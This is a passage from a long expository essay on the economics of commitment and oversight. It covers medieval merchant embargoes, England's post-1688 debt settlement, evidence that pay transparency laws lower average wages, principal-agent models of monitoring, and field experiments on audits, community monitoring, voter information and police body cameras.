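The rewards given to embargo-breakers are a problem for their account. Dessí and Ogilvie report in *Social Capital and Collusion* that after the embargo of 1358 the Flemish rulers granted extensive privileges to Kampen and Nuremberg, the main towns that had broken it. The Prussian towns also received concessions for continuing to trade in 1388. If merchants knew about such rewards, fear of robbery can hardly have kept them at home. Compensation seems a better explanation of why cities settled than of why merchants obeyed. Von der Fehr and Harbord note that German towns joined embargoes when it suited them, which may explain much of their obedience.

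### Guilds as cartels

Dessí and Ogilvie reject the idea that merchant guilds arose to protect traders from foreign rulers. They point out that most guilds were local associations whose members seldom traded abroad. Guilds that did trade abroad often relied on their home governments for protection. When the ruler of Ceuta confiscated Genoese goods in 1231, for example, Genoa sent a fleet. Guilds also made trade more dangerous by fighting one another for privileges, as the Pisans and Genoese did in Acre in the 1220s. A boycott by one guild often left others free to take its business, as when the Genoese and Venetians kept trading with Sicily during the Pisan boycott of 1137.

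In their view, a guild was mainly a bargain between merchants and their own ruler at the expense of everyone else. The ruler gave the guild a monopoly over local trade, and in return it paid him regular fixed sums and often lent him money in wartime. He also no longer needed tax collectors, who knew more than he did about local trade and could keep part of the proceeds.

Greif argued that the cartel theory could not explain why powerful rulers helped foreign merchants to organise, since a stronger guild would only bargain harder against them. He thought rulers did so to make merchants believe their promises. Dessí and Ogilvie answer that rulers had a simpler motive, which was money. Their evidence is strong on the origins of guilds but weaker on whether an embargo could restrain a ruler, because they accept that a partial embargo by a large guild could hurt and that Flanders suffered economically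 from 1358 to 1360.

The two theories are also compatible. In the example, each merchant's trade is worth 200 − *x*, so every newcomer lowers the value of each other merchant's trade by 1. A guild that limited itself to 50 members would raise the value of each member's trade from 100 to 150, although the total would fall from 10,000 to 7,500. An organisation strong enough to protect its members from a ruler is also strong enough to keep competitors out. Greif himself says that the Hansa, once established, crushed rival groups of traders.

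Von der Fehr and Harbord point out that a guild may lose control of the trade if it restricts its numbers too much. The city can admit outsiders and treat them honestly, because each one is still valuable enough that his own threat to leave protects him. In the example, this would continue until about 76 merchants were trading.

### Parliament and the king's debts

Even a complete embargo works only on a ruler who cares about future income. In the example, the condition for honest treatment fails if δ is below 0.6. At 0.5, a ruler who robbed every merchant would gain 600 and lose future income worth only 400. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that war regularly put kings in this position. A king who might lose his throne cared less about being able to borrow ten years later, so he was strongly tempted to default just when he most needed money.

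The Stuart kings of England gave lenders reason for caution. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but not the principal, which the lenders did not get back until 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping. Judges offered limited protection, because the king could dismiss them and sometimes did.

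In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, opponents of James II drove him from the throne, and Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary. North and Weingast argue that the settlement that followed made royal promises believable because the king could no longer break them alone. He now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament also gained the right to audit his spending, so it could see what he was doing and use its control over money to respond. For each new long-term loan, Parliament set aside a particular tax to pay the interest. The lenders behind a large loan in 1694 formed the Bank of England, which could not lend to the king without Parliament's permission.

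If a king ignored these limits, his opponents could remove him, as they had removed Charles I and James II. The settlement and the Declaration of Rights set out what conduct would justify removal. Publishing those conditions arguably served the same purpose as a guild's announcement, since a king's opponents could all tell when he had gone too far. William accepted the limits partly because Parliament agreed to provide enough tax revenue for a major war against France.

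North and Weingast also explain why Parliament did not plunder people itself. The Crown proposed spending and Parliament approved it, so neither could hand out public money alone. Independent courts could resist both. But Parliament represented people with property, and the arrangement mainly protected them.

North and Weingast's evidence comes from the market for government debt. Before 1688 the Crown could borrow only small amounts for short periods, at between 6 and 30 percent, while Holland was borrowing long-term at 4 percent. Between 1688 and 1697 the debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million. The government paid 14 percent on its first large long-term loans in the early 1690s, between 6 and 8 percent by the end of that decade, and 3 percent in the 1730s. Interest rates would normally rise if the government borrowed so much more, so North and Weingast infer that lenders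 considered it much less risky than before.

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found, however, that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability, and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also paid no less interest than European countries that protected property less well. In an earlier paper, they reported that the risk premium on British debt rose in the decades after the revolution. In North and Weingast's own figures, the rate took almost forty years to fall to 3 percent.

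The growth in borrowing is harder to dismiss. Lenders supplied many times more money than before in the middle of a war, though at high interest rates. But the later Stuarts had also borrowed substantial sums, including more than £1 million on which Charles II partly defaulted in 1672. Higher taxes may also explain part of the growth, because they gave the government more income to repay its debts.

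Other critics question whether 1688 was such a turning point. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, reports Gregory Clark's finding that returns on farmland stayed stable through the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. If landowners had feared confiscation before 1688 and felt safe afterwards, returns should have changed. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, contrasts North and Weingast's view that the constitutional changes were deliberately designed with Friedrich Hayek's view that they largely summed up earlier developments.

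Koyama thinks the main achievement was a stable coalition of powerful people who broadly agreed about royal power, religion and foreign policy. On his account, James II fell because his pro-Catholic policies drove away the Tories who had supported the monarchy. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) puts more weight on the rise of commercial farming, which produced a wealthy elite that did not depend on royal favour and so could oppose the king at less risk than courtiers could. North and Weingast also recognise that the rules depended on who held power when Parliament wrote them. They think the Crown would probably have won if the Stuarts had had a standing army.

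## Laws that let workers see each other's pay

Supporters of pay transparency expect workers to gain from learning what their employer pays their colleagues, much as medieval merchants gained when they all learned what a city had done to one of them. A worker who finds out that a colleague earns more for the same job can ask for a raise or look for another job, and an employer who pays women less than men will find it harder to hide the gap.

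The employer is the stronger party here, although the harm is only a lower wage. In *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023) modeled how employers respond once they know that workers will compare wages. In the model, openness makes pay more equal but lowers it on average. They then studied American laws that protect workers who discuss their pay and found that wages fell by about 2 percent.

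### A hidden maximum

In the model, each worker is worth *v* an hour to a firm, and only the firm knows *v*. Before hiring anybody, the firm privately fixes a maximum wage, *w̄*. Each worker has an outside option worth *θ*, which the firm cannot see, and asks for a wage *w*. If *w* is above *w̄*, the firm turns the worker down for good and the worker gets *θ*. Otherwise the firm hires the worker, whose pay then depends on three probabilities:

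- *k* is the chance that the worker gets *w̄* straight away, whatever wage the worker asked for. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson call it the firm's bargaining weight.
- *τ* is the chance that the worker later finds out what colleagues earn.
- *ρ* is the chance that a worker who has found out gets to renegotiate.

A worker who sees everyone's pay can infer *w̄* from the highest wage, ask for exactly that and get it. So there are two ways to end up earning *w̄*. A share *k* of workers get it at once. Of the remaining 1 − *k*, a share *τρ* get it later by renegotiating. The total is

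Ω = *k* + (1 − *k*)*τρ*,

and a hired worker's expected pay is Ω*w̄* + (1 − Ω)*w*.

If *k* is 0.4 and *ρ* is 0.5, then Ω is 0.40 when pay is secret (*τ* = 0). When workers have an 80 percent chance of seeing colleagues' pay (*τ* = 0.8), Ω rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If *k* is 1, Ω is 1 for any *τ*, because the second term is zero.

Ω is the firm's effective bargaining weight because a higher Ω leads the firm to set a lower maximum wage, *w̄*, even though it also means that more workers earn that maximum. If Ω is 0, workers get *w̄* only if they happen to ask for it. The firm can then set this cut-off as high as *v*, because it still makes money on anyone who asks for less. If Ω is 1, everyone gets *w̄*, so the firm is announcing a single take-it-or-leave-it wage. It sets a much lower maximum in this case because every dollar it adds goes to the whole workforce.

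### Why the firm refuses

A single request for a raise shows the same effect. Suppose a worker who is worth $80 an hour to the firm earns $55, asks for $60, and will otherwise leave. If nobody else will hear about the raise, the firm should agree, because it still makes $20 an hour from the worker. But suppose 20 colleagues also earn $55, and each has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of finding out and renegotiating. On average, eight of them will get the same raise, which costs the firm $40 an hour. That is more than the $20 it makes from the first worker, so it does better to let that worker leave.

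*Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, a summary by the same two economists in Microeconomic Insights, describes this as a transfer of bargaining power to the employer. A firm that keeps pay secret can tell one worker it can't afford to pay more, then agree to pay the next one more. When pay is visible, the firm's refusal is believable because everyone knows what giving in would cost. Being able to commit believably can help the stronger player considerably, as it did in the program games.

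To see the effect on a whole workforce, suppose *v* and *θ* are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 an hour. If each side responds as well as it can to the other, the lowest wage anyone asks for is *c* = 50(1 − Ω). A worker asks for *θ*/(2 − Ω) + *c*, and the firm's maximum is (*v* + Ω*c*)/(1 + Ω). The table applies these formulas to a firm that values each worker at $80 an hour.

| | Pay secret (Ω = 0.40) | Pay often visible (Ω = 0.64) | Take-it-or-leave-it wage (Ω = 1) |
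|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's maximum wage | $65.71 | $55.80 | $40 |
| Expected pay, outside option $10 | $48.04 | $44.84 | $40 |
| Expected pay, outside option $30 | $55.54 | $50.14 | $40 |
| Expected pay, outside option $50 | $63.04 | $55.43 | not hired |
| Average pay of those hired | $55 | $49 | $40 |
| Share of applicants hired | 57% | 51% | 40% |

Pay transparency narrows the pay gap between the worker with the best outside option and the one with the worst from $15 to about $10.60. Both earn less, and the firm keeps the difference. Pay falls partly because workers ask for less at the start. They don't want to lose the job by asking for too much, and they can hope to renegotiate later.

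Lower pay does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. This firm hires fewer people because it has cut the maximum it will pay. But a firm for which workers are worth only $40 would hire 18 percent of applicants instead of 11 percent, because applicants ask for less. Averaged over all firms, the share of applicants hired hardly changes (28.0 versus 27.9 percent).

Pay transparency does not harm the workers in the last column, who face a take-it-or-leave-it wage, but only because they had no individual bargaining power to lose. They earn less than anyone else in the table.

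One objection is that workers differ in ability, so a firm can answer a complaint about pay by saying that the colleague is better at the job. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson's *Supplement to "Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency"* (2023) covers a version in which workers don't know whether they are among the more productive. Full openness then narrows pay differences without removing them. The firm may pay less productive workers more than they are worth to it, so that productive colleagues will settle for that wage rather than risk their jobs by asking for the higher one. Under fairly mild conditions, average pay is the same as it would be if all workers knew how productive they were.

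### Thirteen American states

Between 2004 and 2016, thirteen US states passed laws protecting private-sector workers who tell colleagues what they earn or ask what their colleagues earn. These laws raise *τ* only to the extent that workers are willing to discuss their pay, because employers don't have to publish anything.

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson compared wages from 2000 to 2016 in an event study, which compares the change in wages around the year each state passed its law with the change in states that had no such law at the time. Wages were 2.2 percent lower after one year and 2.7 percent lower by the third, or $1,350 a year on a $50,000 salary.

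The estimate holds under most changes of method. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson tried four other versions, in which the first-year fall ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 percent and the third-year fall from 2.4 to 2.9 percent. When they assigned the laws to states at random a thousand times, chance alone seldom produced such a result. The evidence is weakest in the version that gives each region of the country its own wage trend. The third-year fall is then 2.4 percent, but an estimate that large would appear about one time in seven even if the laws had no effect.

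Employment didn't fall. In one version of the analysis, the share of people working full-time in the private sector was about 0.75 percent higher by the third year, which is only weak evidence of a rise. Public employees provide a rough check on the theory, because many of their salaries were already public and the laws should have changed little for them. Their wages fell by an average of 1.1 percent, but the margin of error runs from a 3.0 percent fall to a 0.9 percent rise. This range is consistent with either no effect or the same effect as in the private sector, and Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson rightly warn against reading much into the result.

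The model also predicts that wages should fall most among workers who can bargain for themselves, because those who must accept a standard wage have nothing to lose. Wages fell by 3.1 percent among workers with four-year degrees, 1.3 percent among those with some college education, and 0.9 percent among those with none. In the least unionised quarter of occupations, where unions or collective agreements cover about 2 percent of workers, wages fell by 3.6 percent in three years. In the most unionised quarter, where coverage is about 20 percent, they fell by 1.8 percent.

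These differences run in the predicted direction, but they are less sharp than the theory implies. The declines for workers without any college and for the most unionised quarter are too small to distinguish from zero, and the estimates for the three education groups are too imprecise to distinguish from one another. One would expect some decline even in the most unionised quarter, because most workers there are outside any collective agreement.

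A more serious gap is that the wage data don't show who works for whom. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson can see that pay fell after the laws, but not whether firms turned down raises or pay differences between colleagues narrowed. Their bargaining model is a good explanation of the fall and correctly predicts the pattern across groups, but the American data don't test its central mechanism directly.

### Five countries

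Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson therefore also collected every study they could find, up to May 2021, of how a real transparency policy had affected the pay of all the workers it applied to. They found nine studies, in eight papers, of six policies in Canada, Denmark, Austria, Britain and the United States. Some policies revealed individual salaries and others only the difference between men's and women's pay. In the table, "coverage" means the share of workers with a union or collective agreement.

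| Setting | What became visible | Coverage | Change in average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian academics with a union | Individual salaries | 100% | −0.1% |
| Austria (two studies) | Gender pay differences | 99% | 0.0%, +0.2% |
| Denmark | Gender pay differences | 67% | −1.0% |
| Britain (two studies) | Gender pay differences | 30% | −0.8%, −1.7% |
| US academics | Individual salaries | 25% | −0.9% |
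| California city employees | Individual salaries | 17% | −1.4% |
| Canadian academics without a union | Individual salaries | 0% | −2.4% |

Publishing a gender pay gap has much the same effect as publishing salaries, possibly because workers can infer a firm's maximum from its gap. In the model, if men tend to have better outside options, a firm with a higher maximum will also have a wider gap. Few workers would actually do this calculation, but they may still use a published gap to judge roughly how much room there is for a raise.

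There are only nine studies, and countries that differ in coverage also differ in many other ways. Some papers reported several estimates, and Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson chose those that best matched their theory, which is defensible but somewhat favors the theory. The two Canadian rows are the most informative because they come from the same study of similar workers, although universities with unions may differ from those without in other ways.

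### What unions change

The table suggests that collective wage-setting removes most of the harm, but not that openness raises pay where unions are strong. In the three studies where nearly everyone had a union or collective agreement, average pay hardly changed (−0.1 to +0.2 percent).

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson's model of collective bargaining couldn't have predicted a rise in average pay. In the model, a union receives a fixed budget per worker and always spends all of it, so openness can affect only how the money is shared out. The model leaves out how the union and the firm agree on the budget, which is where one might expect openness to help. A union that knew exactly what a firm paid, and what it could afford, might demand more. Studies so far have found no sign of this, but they don't rule it out.

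A union does remove the firm's argument that a raise for one worker will spread to the rest. Because the union already bargains for everyone, the firm learns nothing and gains no excuse when workers compare their pay. Like the merchants' embargo, collective bargaining makes the stronger side's business with the whole group depend on how it treats the group's members, whereas workers who have only the pay information must still bargain individually.

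### Narrower gaps between men and women

Many supporters of these laws care more about unfair pay differences than about average pay, and the evidence on pay differences is more favorable to them. Marginal Revolution's *Do pay transparency laws raise wages?* (2023), a blog post quoting a press report, gives the main estimates. Canadian disclosure laws narrowed the pay gap between male and female professors by 20 to 30 percent, and a 2006 Danish law narrowed the gender pay gap by 13 percent at the firms it covered.

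Women in Denmark gained little money, however. According to figures that Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson collected, men's pay fell by 1.5 percent as a result of the law while women's rose by about 0.4 percent. In the two British studies, men's pay fell by 1.4 and 2.6 percent, and women's rose by 0.2 percent at most. Someone who thinks equal pay matters in itself can still count the smaller gap as progress, but employers kept most of the money that men lost.

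Among Canadian academics with a union, women's pay rose by 1.8 percent and men's fell by 0.9 percent, so most of the narrowing in the pay gap came from raises for women. Where there was no union, pay fell by 2.4 percent for both men and women, and the gap did not change. A single study can't settle the matter, but these results are what one would expect if a union with a fixed budget used the new information to share the money more equally.

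In the thirteen American states, wages fell 1.6 percent for women and 2.0 percent for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Women may also be more likely than men to work in the kinds of jobs where the laws lowered wages most, which would hide some of their gains relative to male colleagues in the same firm.

### Seeing what other employers pay

The laws discussed so far show workers only what their own firm pays. In a review of the research, *Is Pay Transparency Good?*, Cullen (2024) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about policies that reveal pay differences between employers. These policies have encouraged people to apply to better-paying firms and negotiate higher pay, and have made employers compete harder on wages.

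This fits the model better than it first appears to, because learning what another firm pays can improve a worker's outside option, while learning what a colleague earns does not. In the earlier example, openness inside the firm cut the expected pay of a worker with a $30 outside option from $55.54 to $50.14. If the same worker then discovered an alternative worth $50, expected pay would rise to $55.43, almost what it was when pay was secret. The example understates the possible gain, because the firm would also have to change its maximum if everybody's alternatives improved.

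A job advertisement that states the pay gives people this information when it is most useful, before they have chosen an employer. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson studied a version of their model with several firms, and workers were still better off on average when pay was secret. But in that version workers approach the firms in a fixed order and see each firm's wages only when they reach it. They can't use the information to decide where to apply, so the result is weak evidence about advertisements.

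Cullen also reviews policies that show workers what their seniors earn. These policies tend to give workers a more accurate and more optimistic view of their own prospects, and to make them more motivated and productive. Firms have less reason to resist raises under these policies, because a junior employee who learns the boss's salary has a reason to seek promotion but little basis for demanding the same pay for a different job.

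### The European directive

The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 combines several of these kinds of openness. Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) describes its main rules. Employers must be much clearer from the start about what a job pays and how they set that pay, and they may no longer ask applicants what they earned before. Employees can ask for the average pay of colleagues who do the same or equivalent work. Employers must pay men and women equally for such work. In 2024, women in the EU earned on average 11.1 percent less per hour than men.

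Clearer information about pay should help applicants compare employers. The ban on asking about previous pay also helps them, because it hides information a firm could use to guess how little they would accept. But the right to learn colleagues' average pay could lower wages, since the model predicts the same result from averages as from individual salaries. However, a woman who discovers a gap under the directive can rely on a legal right to equal pay as well as her own bargaining power, so her employer can't refuse her simply because others would ask for the same.

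Member states had until June 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. By 18 September, only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had done so fully. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had introduced part of it, and another 13 countries were working on bills. Austria, Croatia, Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Luxembourg had published no legislation, although Austria and Denmark had older laws, which are included in the five-country comparison.

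The European Commission had not started formal proceedings against any of the latecomers by that date. A week later it opened cases over other late directives, on subjects from hydrogen to human trafficking, but The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) doesn't list the pay directive among them. Spain's decree came into force on 19 November. On that day, the law firm Littler's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026) still described Spain as days away from finishing the process.

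Most of the evidence on wages therefore comes from older, narrower laws. The American estimates needed three years of data after each law. On that schedule, the first comparable results for the directive would arrive around 2029.

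## Officials and police under observation

Employers could respond to pay transparency by refusing raises, and workers who bargained alone could do little about it. Public officials should be easier to restrain, because they exercise power on behalf of the people they might harm. Economists call the person who delegates a task the *principal* and the one who carries it out the *agent*. If a village's residents let a committee spend the money for a new road, the residents are the principal and the committee is the agent. But the committee is the dominant party while it has the money, and the residents are safe only if they can find out what it does and respond.

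### Pay that depends on what the principal sees

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom 1979) explains why principals gain from watching their agents. The principal wants the agent to make an effort but sees only the result, which also depends on luck. If the principal could see the effort, it could pay a fixed wage and penalize slacking. Otherwise, it has to tie pay to the result. The agent then bears the risk of bad luck, which makes him expensive to motivate.

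In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. With Holmstrom's numbers, if the owner can see the repairman's effort, the repairman gets a fixed wage and puts in an effort of 1. If the owner sees only how long the machine runs, the best contract pays more for longer runs, and the effort falls to 0.5. A weighted measure of the welfare of the owner and the repairman falls from 0.75 to about 0.56.

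Suppose the owner can also find out which part of the machine failed. For the same running time, the best contract then pays the repairman more if the failed part was outside his control. Holmstrom proved that extra information can make both sides better off exactly when it reveals something about the agent's effort that the result alone does not. By this standard, even casual supervision has some value if it is free. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) derived a condition for cases where Holmstrom's mathematical method may fail.

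The information is valuable here only because the agent's pay can depend on it. If the principal must pay the same wage whatever it sees, the agent puts in the same effort whether or not it is watched.

Holmstrom also noted that a principal who can impose heavy penalties does not need to check often. Suppose an official who cares only about money could steal $100, and inspectors always recognise theft when they check. If they check 4 percent of projects, only a penalty above $2,500 will deter the official. If they check every project, any penalty above $100 is enough. But if the heaviest penalty available is $50, the official steals even when inspection is certain.

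### When watching makes decisions worse

Voters can't pay a mayor according to a formula. Many officials work mainly to convince the people who appoint or elect them that they are able. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that the people such an official answers to may gain from seeing the official's results but lose from seeing the official's decisions.

The numbers in his example would fit a city treasurer who puts the city's reserves into either shares or bonds each year. Shares do better in half of all years and bonds in the other half. Half of all treasurers are able, but neither the council nor the treasurer knows whether this one is. An able treasurer's research is always right in years when shares will do better, but no more reliable than a coin toss in years when bonds will. A less able treasurer's research is no more reliable than a coin toss in any year.

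A treasurer who follows her research makes the right choice 75 percent of the time if she is able and 50 percent if she isn't, for an average of 62.5 percent. If the council learns only whether she was right, she does best to follow the research, because being right is the only way to look able. After a right choice, the council puts the chance that she is able at 60 percent, and after a wrong one at 33 percent. (Prat's paper gives 40 percent for a wrong choice, but his assumptions imply a third.)

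If the council also sees what she bought and expects treasurers to follow their research, it will take the purchase into account when estimating the chance that she is able.

| | She bought shares | She bought bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Shares did better | 67% | 0% |
| Bonds did better | 50% | 50% |

If the treasurer buys bonds in a year when shares do better, she proves that she isn't able, because an able treasurer always recognises such a year. Buying shares never makes her look worse than buying bonds and may make her look much better. So she buys shares even when her research favours bonds, and is right only half the time. Once the council realises she does this, it can no longer use her choice to tell good treasurers from bad ones.

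This happens because ability matters much more in one kind of year than in the other. If an able treasurer's research also identified at least three-quarters of the years when bonds do better, treasurers would follow their research even under observation. The council would then gain from seeing their choices, because it could judge their ability more accurately.

It is also hard to keep decisions secret. Once the treasurer has chosen, the council always learns something by looking, so it has to commit beforehand to not looking. Prat found that decisions are safer to publish when results are easy to see, since fear of failure discourages officials from ignoring what they know. He thinks this may explain why Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, doesn't release papers about a decision until the government has carried it out. He also cites a 1992 study in which American pension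 funds earned less on shares than mutual funds did. Pension fund clients talk to managers about strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at returns. The finding fits his theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

Prat's treasurer is honest and only wants to look clever. Prat's result is therefore a reason to be careful about watching people exercise judgment, but not an argument against inspecting officials who might steal.

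### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared two ways of watching officials who might steal. The experiment covered 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme, funded by a World Bank loan, gave a typical village about $8,800 for such work, more than its government usually spent in a year. An elected team in each village bought the materials and hired the workers.

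The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of these projects. Olken picked some villages at random and told them before building began that an audit was certain. In a separate random selection of villages, his staff distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the public meetings at which the project team had to account for its spending. Anyone was allowed to attend, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to come uninvited. The village head normally issued the invitations and could fill the room with supporters. Some villages also received anonymous comment forms, and Olken's staff read out a summary of the answers at the meetings.

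To measure theft, engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate how much material they contained, surveyed local prices, and asked workers what they had earned. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. He also had four short test roads built to find out how much sand and rock disappears without theft. The table shows the share of road spending that was missing. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals implied by Olken's standard errors.

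| | Missing without it | Missing with it | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% | −8.5 (−17.1 to +0.1) |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% | −2.1 (−9.0 to +4.8) |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% | −2.2 (−8.1 to +3.7) |

Olken concluded from several analyses that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or roughly 30 percent of what would otherwise have gone missing. The evidence is stronger when the analysis includes smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls. The estimated effect was only 4.8 points in one analysis of the roads alone.

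Olken found that the invitations had no statistically significant effect on total missing spending, but the range of uncertainty includes a reduction as large as the estimate for audits, so the experiment can't show that invitations made no difference. The outcomes of the meetings suggest the effect was small. Only 3 percent of meetings agreed on a serious response, such as returning money or asking for an outside audit. The comment forms raised that share by 1.5 percentage points.

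Invitations raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting and cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the method. They had no effect on the theft of materials, which made up much more of the villages' spending. Officials typically stole wages by asking people to work for free and then billing the project for their labour. A worker who discovered this could demand the money, whereas someone who exposed missing gravel would get only a slightly better road, shared with about 2,500 other adults.

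Better information about wages doesn't seem to explain the difference. In a survey, villagers' suspicions of corruption rose somewhat with overpricing of materials but were almost unrelated to missing wages. Invitations reduced wage theft less where more workers came from other villages and so could not attend the meetings. Olken treats this result as speculative because he did not randomize where the workers came from.

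The comment forms seem to have worked mainly by showing villagers that others shared their complaints, and less by revealing new problems. A villager who challenged the project team could then expect support, much as a merchant could after a guild announced an embargo. But the forms reduced missing spending only where schools distributed them. Local leaders who helped to hand out the forms could steer them towards their own supporters.

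### What the auditors could do

Audits reduced theft even though village officials were rarely prosecuted. The auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so officials risked being shamed, having to return the money and losing the next election. The threat of an audit alone appears to have been enough, because about as much spending was missing in villages audited during construction as in those still waiting for an audit.

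Even so, about a fifth of the money went missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as missing receipts or improper tenders, which can embarrass an official without proving theft. Olken estimated that audits cut missing spending to about 6 percent where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. Holmstrom's theory would predict this, since the same information deters more when a heavier penalty depends on it.

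About 30 percent of households had someone in paid work on the road. Audits also raised the chance of such work for relatives of the project's head by about 14 percentage points compared with other households, a favour the auditors weren't checking for. Olken leans towards thinking that jobs for relatives replaced some of the stolen money, although project heads may have trusted their relatives to work harder.

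### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

Citizens who monitored clinics in Uganda seemed at first to do much better than Olken's villagers. Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson ran an experiment in 50 rural communities, half of which received report cards on their local clinic. Organisers then held meetings where residents and health workers agreed on improvements. *Power to the People* (2009) reported that after a year about a fifth more people were using these clinics for outpatient care, and about a third fewer children under five were dying, than in the comparison communities. A follow-up found that the benefits had lasted.

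*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate that programme as closely as possible with 187 clinics in sixteen districts. Community meetings drew about 100 people on average. Residents and staff then met to agree on what each group would do, and organisers returned every six months to check progress. The researchers followed 7,288 households and measured the effects after about eight months and again after twenty.

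The quality of care improved slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations on a combined scale, where researchers conventionally consider 0.2 a small effect. Patients were somewhat more likely to have privacy during an examination and a clear explanation of their diagnosis, and clinics were 5.9 percentage points less likely to run out of important medicines. Patients were also slightly more satisfied. But the programme didn't lead citizens to monitor staff more closely, and it had no detectable effect on how much people used the clinics or how many children died.

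These null results are more informative than the one for Olken's invitations because the estimates are much more precise. The confidence intervals rule out an increase in citizen monitoring of more than about 0.06 standard deviations and a reduction in child deaths of more than about 0.03. Raffler and colleagues are less certain whether staff felt more pressure from citizens, because they had only one observation of this per clinic.

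After the first eight months, fewer than 20 percent of households in the communities that got the programme had heard of the meetings. Raffler and colleagues put less weight on this than on citizens' lack of any practical way to penalize health workers, because they think 100 people at a meeting should have been enough to put pressure on a clinic. Staff could also blame shortages of money, medicines or colleagues. Citizens could not easily tell whether the excuse was true, so, as in Holmstrom's model, a bad result didn't by itself show who was at fault.

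Local government officials did have authority over the staff. Where they attended the meetings, the effect on quality was almost twice as large, though citizens still didn't exert more pressure. The officials chose whether to attend, so those clinics may have differed in other ways. But the pattern resembles Olken's finding that auditors reduced theft more clearly than villagers did.

It is still unclear why the first trial was so much more successful. Raffler and colleagues think the main reason is that health conditions had improved. When the original programme began in 2004, about 117 of every 1,000 Ugandan children died before the age of five, compared with 59 when their own trial began ten years later. A similar programme reduced child deaths in Sierra Leone, where the rate was 145, but had no detectable effect on the use or quality of care in Indonesia and Tanzania, where it was 28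 and 59. In the new trial, too, child deaths fell in the areas where they had been most common. Chance may also have made the first trial's gains look larger than they were, since that trial covered only 50 communities. In Sierra Leone, more people went to the clinics but put no more pressure on the staff, so the lives saved there are not evidence that citizens had gained power over health workers.

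### Telling voters about politicians

Unlike Ugandan patients, who cannot remove a nurse, voters can remove a politician. If a lack of sanctions was the problem in the clinics, information should be more useful before an election.

*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combined six experiments in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. Within two months of an election, voters received flyers, text messages or videos about how their representatives had performed. For example, voters in Benin learned how active their representative was in parliament compared with others, and voters in Mexico learned about misuse of municipal money. The researchers expected support for the incumbent to rise when the news was better than a voter had believed and to fall when it was worse.

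Neither good nor bad news about politicians had a clear effect on voters' support for them. Good news raised support by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (range −2.0 to +3.2), and bad news raised it by 0.4 (−2.8 to +3.5). Turnout didn't change detectably either. Voters had plenty to learn, because their earlier beliefs about their politicians were almost unrelated to the politicians' performance.

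The researchers had published their analysis plan beforehand and promised to report the results whatever they were, so they are unlikely to have picked only the most interesting figures. With about 24,000 observations, the trials had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in the votes of about five people in every hundred. The results are good evidence against large average effects, but they don't rule out that bad news reduces an incumbent's vote by two or three points, which could decide a close election.

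The part of the experiments common to all six teams also gave the information to each voter privately, so the results can't show what would happen if the news became common knowledge, or whether politicians behave better because they expect voters to find out. Raffler and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch on that second question. It found that Ugandan politicians performed better when voters were going to hear about their work, but only in constituencies with competitive elections, because safe incumbents had less reason to care what voters knew.

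### Cameras on police officers

A police officer can do more immediate harm than a village treasurer, and often no one else is there to see it. Schneier and Brin agreed that the public should be able to watch the police, and body cameras seemed a cheap way to do it.

Much of the early enthusiasm for police body cameras came from Rialto, a small city in California. In a year-long study published in 2015, Barak Ariel, Alex Sutherland and William Farrar, the city's police chief, randomly assigned officers to wear cameras on about half of 988 shifts. Officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without. Complaints fell by about 90 percent from the year before.

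The difference of 17 to 8 comes from only 25 incidents, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine if cameras made no difference. The same 54 or so officers worked both kinds of shift, so habits they formed with the camera may have carried over to days without it, which would make the true effect larger than it appears. The fall in complaints is harder to interpret because it compares one year with another. It may mean that officers behaved better, or that people stopped making complaints that a recording might contradict.

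In a much larger trial in Washington, DC, David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned 2,224 officers to wear cameras or go without. They reported in 2019 that cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on the use of force, complaints and the outcomes of court cases.
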